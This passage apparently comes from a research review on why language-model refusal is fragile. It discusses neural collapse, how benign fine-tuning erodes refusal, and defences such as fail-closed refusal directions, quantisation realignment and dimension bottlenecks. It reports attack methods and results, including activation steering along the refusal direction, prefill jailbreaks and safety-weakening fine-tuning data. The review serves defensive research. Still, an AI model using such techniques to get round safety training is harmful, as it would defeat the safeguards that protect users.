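Neural collapse and Labunets's mechanism start from the same gradient. It pushes examples with the same label towards the same weight vector, which tends to bring their features together. If we treat the first token as the label, refusals that all begin with "I" form a single class, and full collapse would give their refusal vectors a stable rank of exactly 1.

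But a low stable rank does not imply collapse. Vectors of length 1 and 3 on the same line have a stable rank of 1 but lie at different points. The measured values are also far from collapse. If the refused and answered groups have equal scatter, spread over many directions, the stable rank is about 1 + s/d², where s is the average squared distance of a refused request from its group's mean and d is the distance between the two means. The ratio of total scatter that Rupa uses for image classifiers would then be 4s/d². A stable rank of 1.5 corresponds to a ratio of 2, while Rupa's criterion of 0.01 would require a stable rank of about 1.0025.

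The timing also differs. Neural collapse strengthens over long training, but in Labunets's chemistry runs, removal had its largest effect when the refusal rate first reached its maximum and a smaller effect later. Labunets also studied middle layers and did not measure NC1 to NC4.

Li and colleagues found that finer labels make an image classifier harder to fool, because it learns a separate direction for each cluster of inputs. This is probably the closest parallel to using 16 openings, which divides one refusal class into 16. But Li and colleagues' labels matched real clusters, whereas Labunets assigned the openings by sampling. If a request gives no clue to its opening, the best prediction for a new request is a probability of 1/16 for each, which a single shared feature can produce. A model can memorise the openings for 40 questions, but with many thousands of requests, the average push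 from training would be towards the mean of the 16 weight vectors, which is a single direction. Varied openings might therefore protect a large model only if they depend on the request, as the topic overviews in extended refusals do. Training on a large set of refusals, once with random openings and once with openings matched to the topic, would test this.

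## Why does fine-tuning weaken refusal, and can a different geometry resist it?

Companies often fine-tune chat models on their own data, such as customer questions or worked maths problems, and this can weaken refusal even when none of the data is harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned models. Most runs used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them. In 84 of the 138 models, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

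How much fine-tuning weakened refusal depended on the kind of data. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened it in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, raising compliance by a median of 22 points. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Instruction data probably weakens refusal because it teaches a model to start answering at once. This pushes the feature just before the reply towards tokens that open an answer, the reverse of what refusal training does. Harmful instructions look more like Alpaca's instructions than like maths problems, so the push from Alpaca probably carries over to them more.

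### Sensitive directions in the weights

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain why fine-tuning weakens refusal through the geometry of the model's weights. They use "alignment collapse" to mean the loss of safe behaviour, not neural collapse.

Let Δθ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. For small changes, the average drop in the log-probability of safe replies is approximately

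safety loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the model's output probabilities on safety examples. Suppose F has the value 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A step of 0.1 then costs 0.5 in the first direction and only 0.00005 in the second.

Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe replies and found a few directions with much larger values than the rest. Some concentration is unavoidable because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline. In the paper's starting model, the strongest direction held 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions.

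If safety depends on so few directions, a random change to the weights should be almost harmless. With a billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, on average only a ten-millionth of a random step's squared length lies along them. Fine-tuning steps are not random, but the first one might still miss the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues' main theorem describes how later steps could drift into them.

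Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time t,

Δθ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

The theorem assumes that g has almost no component along the sensitive directions, but that Hg has a component of at least γ along them, after weighting by F. Movement along these directions then grows as γt²/2. The safety loss depends on the square of this movement, so it grows as γ²t⁴/8, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

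For example, suppose an ordinary weight x and a safety-sensitive weight y both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. The first step changes only x, because the slope along y is −x, which is zero. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the loss, so y begins to grow as t²/2.

But the conclusion does not follow from these assumptions alone. The proof's lower bound on the safety loss subtracts an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. If the safety loss in the example were ½(y − x²/2)², it would be just as sharp along y at the start, and all the assumptions would hold. Yet training would closely follow the curve y = x²/2, where the safety loss is zero. The theorem needs a further condition to rule out such curved valleys. Springer and colleagues also did not measure γ, because the second derivatives take too much computation. Their mechanism is plausible,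 but they have not shown that the damage is inevitable.

### Does overlap predict the damage?

They measured an overlap score by putting the actual weight change Δθ into ΔθᵀFΔθ, one weight matrix at a time, after compressing both Δθ and F with a random projection. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another model rate the replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the results when training could change all the weights.

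| Training data | Overlap | Harm score, Qwen3-1.7B | Harm score, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | Low | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Random Alpaca examples | Low | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| Maths problems | Low | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca examples selected to weaken safety | Not clearly higher | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | High | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | High | 3.86 | 3.65 |
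| Openly harmful replies | High | 3.98 | 4.51 |

High overlap always came with serious damage, but some datasets with low overlap were harmful too. The score failed to flag the selected Alpaca examples, where a warning would help most because they look harmless. Maths problems also did nearly as much damage to Qwen as the high-overlap datasets. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relationship to harm.

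Some correlation is expected, since the score approximates the safety loss itself. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but in this form a developer would have to fine-tune the model first to obtain the weight change it requires.

Guo and colleagues give a partly conflicting account. In their experiments, safety training made the largest Fisher values about a hundred times smaller in most layers, so the aligned model was in a flatter region. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the largest Fisher value in part of the last layer 11-fold for refusals, but only 1.2-fold for science questions. The rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to as much as 86%. Random examples did about as much damage as specially selected ones, whereas in Springer and colleagues' Llama model the selected examples did far more damage than random ones.

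The changes in refusal may partly cause the changes in sharpness. Guo and colleagues computed F from gradients towards a refusal, and the gradient for a token of probability p includes a factor of 1 − p. If safety training raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the square of this factor falls 81-fold. If fine-tuning then lowers p to 0.67, the square rises 11-fold. This would not explain why the middle layers continued to flatten during fine-tuning, so sharpness may still play some part.

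### Does the separation between requests shrink?

The features also change. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, averaged Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations over the tokens of each request and measured, in every layer,

S = ‖μ_benign − μ_malicious‖ / (average distance of a request from its own class mean)

Fine-tuning lowered S in most layers, and lowered it further when 5% of the training examples were malicious. The rate of harmful replies was 3% after training on clean Alpaca data and 40% with the malicious examples mixed in. A lower S means the groups are more spread out relative to the gap between them, which is the opposite of what happens in neural collapse. Halving S roughly quadruples the ratio of total scatter that Rupa used for image classifiers.

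Cao and colleagues found that how much separation between harmful and harmless requests is lost depends on the position in the prompt. They trained linear probes to separate the two groups in each original model, then applied them to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the separation was 97% to 113% of its original value in every model, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. At the last chat-formatting token, just before the reply, the median was 38% in models whose refusal had weakened and 87% in the others. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained there (rank correlation −0.87).

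Part of this drop is a general effect of fine-tuning. A probe for request length also lost separation just before the reply, falling to 58% where refusal had weakened and 72% where it had not. But the harmfulness probe's separation tracked refusal much more closely.

The two studies differ partly in what they measured. Cao and colleagues also averaged over the tokens of the request and found that separation fell by at most a tenth. Their measure includes scatter only along the probe's direction, while S includes scatter in every direction, even those unrelated to harm. Tan and colleagues' largest drop also came from training on malicious examples.

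These results neither support nor refute the idea that neural collapse makes refusal brittle. The NC1 metric for two groups is 2/d², where d is their separation, so keeping only 38% of d multiplies NC1 by about seven. These models therefore moved away from collapse as their refusal weakened. But the hypothesis is about the effect of clustering before fine-tuning. Testing it would require applying the same fine-tuning to models that start with different degrees of clustering, and checking whether the most tightly clustered ones lose more refusal.

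In Cao and colleagues' models, fine-tuning moved some harmful requests much further than others, and the ones that the models answered had moved furthest. This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which all refused requests share a single point and fine-tuning moves that point across a boundary. If that were so, the models would start answering all of them together.

### Weights that support harmful replies

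Safety training also affects the weights that a model uses to write harmful replies once refusal has failed. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, estimated how much each weight contributes to such replies, excluded weights important for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. Removing only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful replies, even under jailbreaks that bypass refusal. Removing weights identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and other kinds of harm.

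This separation from ordinary abilities was clearer in aligned models than in their pretrained versions. In OLMo-3-7B, the separation depended mostly on refusal until preference training, after which it remained even with refusal disabled. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of safety training, because later versions of a model have also had other training.

The separation makes it easier to suppress harmful writing while keeping a model's understanding of harm. The edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, which is useful for content moderation. Suppressing harmful writing permanently is harder, because fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability. Much of the underlying knowledge must therefore have remained, as it did in image classifiers that had lost a class's output. The edit also affected related harmless requests. The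 models followed instructions less well and refused ordinary questions about finance more often.

### Keeping or restoring the separation

One remedy is to preserve or restore the geometry that fine-tuning damages. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples steadily weakened its refusal-related directions, and proposes preserving these directions during training.

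Tan and colleagues restore the separation afterwards, during quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Their method adjusts the quantisation settings to move the activations of malicious requests away from the benign side of the original model's probes, while barely changing benign ones. Averaged over clean Alpaca data and four proportions of malicious examples, harmful replies fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy on a knowledge test fell by 0.7 points. The best competing defence reduced harmful replies to 12.7%. The method took under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. This is some evidence that greater separation helps refusal, although the main test used plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks.

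Restoring refusal may be fairly easy because the model can still recognise harm. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples restored much of it, and that starting the reply with a refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful replies without any training. LoRA and an optimiser that limits sharpness reduced the initial damage, but both protected less as the fine-tuning data grew.

### Several independent ways to refuse

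Another approach is to build a model whose refusal does not depend on a single direction. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) find a direction that controls refusal, block it, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without it. They repeat this for up to ten rounds, each time finding a new direction and blocking it along with the earlier ones. A second term in the loss keeps the answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

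Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate of attacks fell from 28% to 1.6%. The strongest competing defence, which trains the model against worst-case changes to its activations, reached 2.1%, and the difference could be due to chance. But Coalson and Hong's models answered 88% of harmless test requests, compared with 78% for that defence, and each update took about a fifth of the computation. The average includes some large losses. Llama-2-7B, for example, answered only 46% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 72%.

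The directions seem to provide redundancy. In Llama-3-8B, blocking all ten raised the rate of harmful replies only from 0% to 1%. Doing the same in a version whose training had blocked only the latest direction in each round raised the rate to 97%. However, removing a single new direction, optimised on the finished model, raised the first model's rate to 17%, so it still depended partly on a direction outside the original ten. When an attacker could write the start of its reply, that model also gave harmful replies in at least 83% of cases.

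### Fewer dimensions

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, suggest that larger models are easier to manipulate because their wider layers represent abstract concepts along clear linear directions. They tried two ways of reducing the dimension. One applies a random projection inside one attention head of every layer. The other adds a bottleneck near the start of the model that halves each activation's dimension and then restores it. Both require fine-tuning on refusals.

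The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests while an attacker shifted its activations along the refusal direction. Each control had the same fine-tuning as the method to its left, but without the change in dimension.

| Model | No defence | Random projection | Its control | Bottleneck | Its control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3% | 94% | 66% | 95% | 55% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 41% | 90% | 37% | 82% | 0% |
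| Qwen2-7B | 11% | 89% | 14% | 23% | 8% |

The random projection protected all three models, but the Llama version did extremely poorly on maths problems, dialogue summaries and database queries. The bottleneck version stayed close to the original on these tasks, but the bottleneck barely protected Qwen. The same attack also makes models refuse harmless requests, and the defended models still refused 30% to 76% of them.

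The controls show that the added components help, but the proposed explanation is doubtful. Teo and colleagues prove that an upper bound on how well linear rules can fit random labels is proportional to the square root of the dimension, so the bottleneck lowers it. But harmful and harmless requests are not randomly labelled, and separating two groups takes only one of the 1,536 or more dimensions that the bottleneck leaves. These random projections are also designed to preserve distances, so they should keep well-separated groups apart. Harmful and harmless requests did overlap in plots of the two main directions of variation in the modified Llama models, but a linear probe might still separate them using other directions.

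The main tests of both approaches used jailbreaks or changes to activations, so they do not show whether the defended models would keep refusing after fine-tuning. Independent refusal directions might not help much, because they all have to influence the same feature just before the reply, which is where Cao and colleagues found the damage. A simple test would be to fine-tune defended and undefended copies of a model on Alpaca and compare how many harmful requests each answers.
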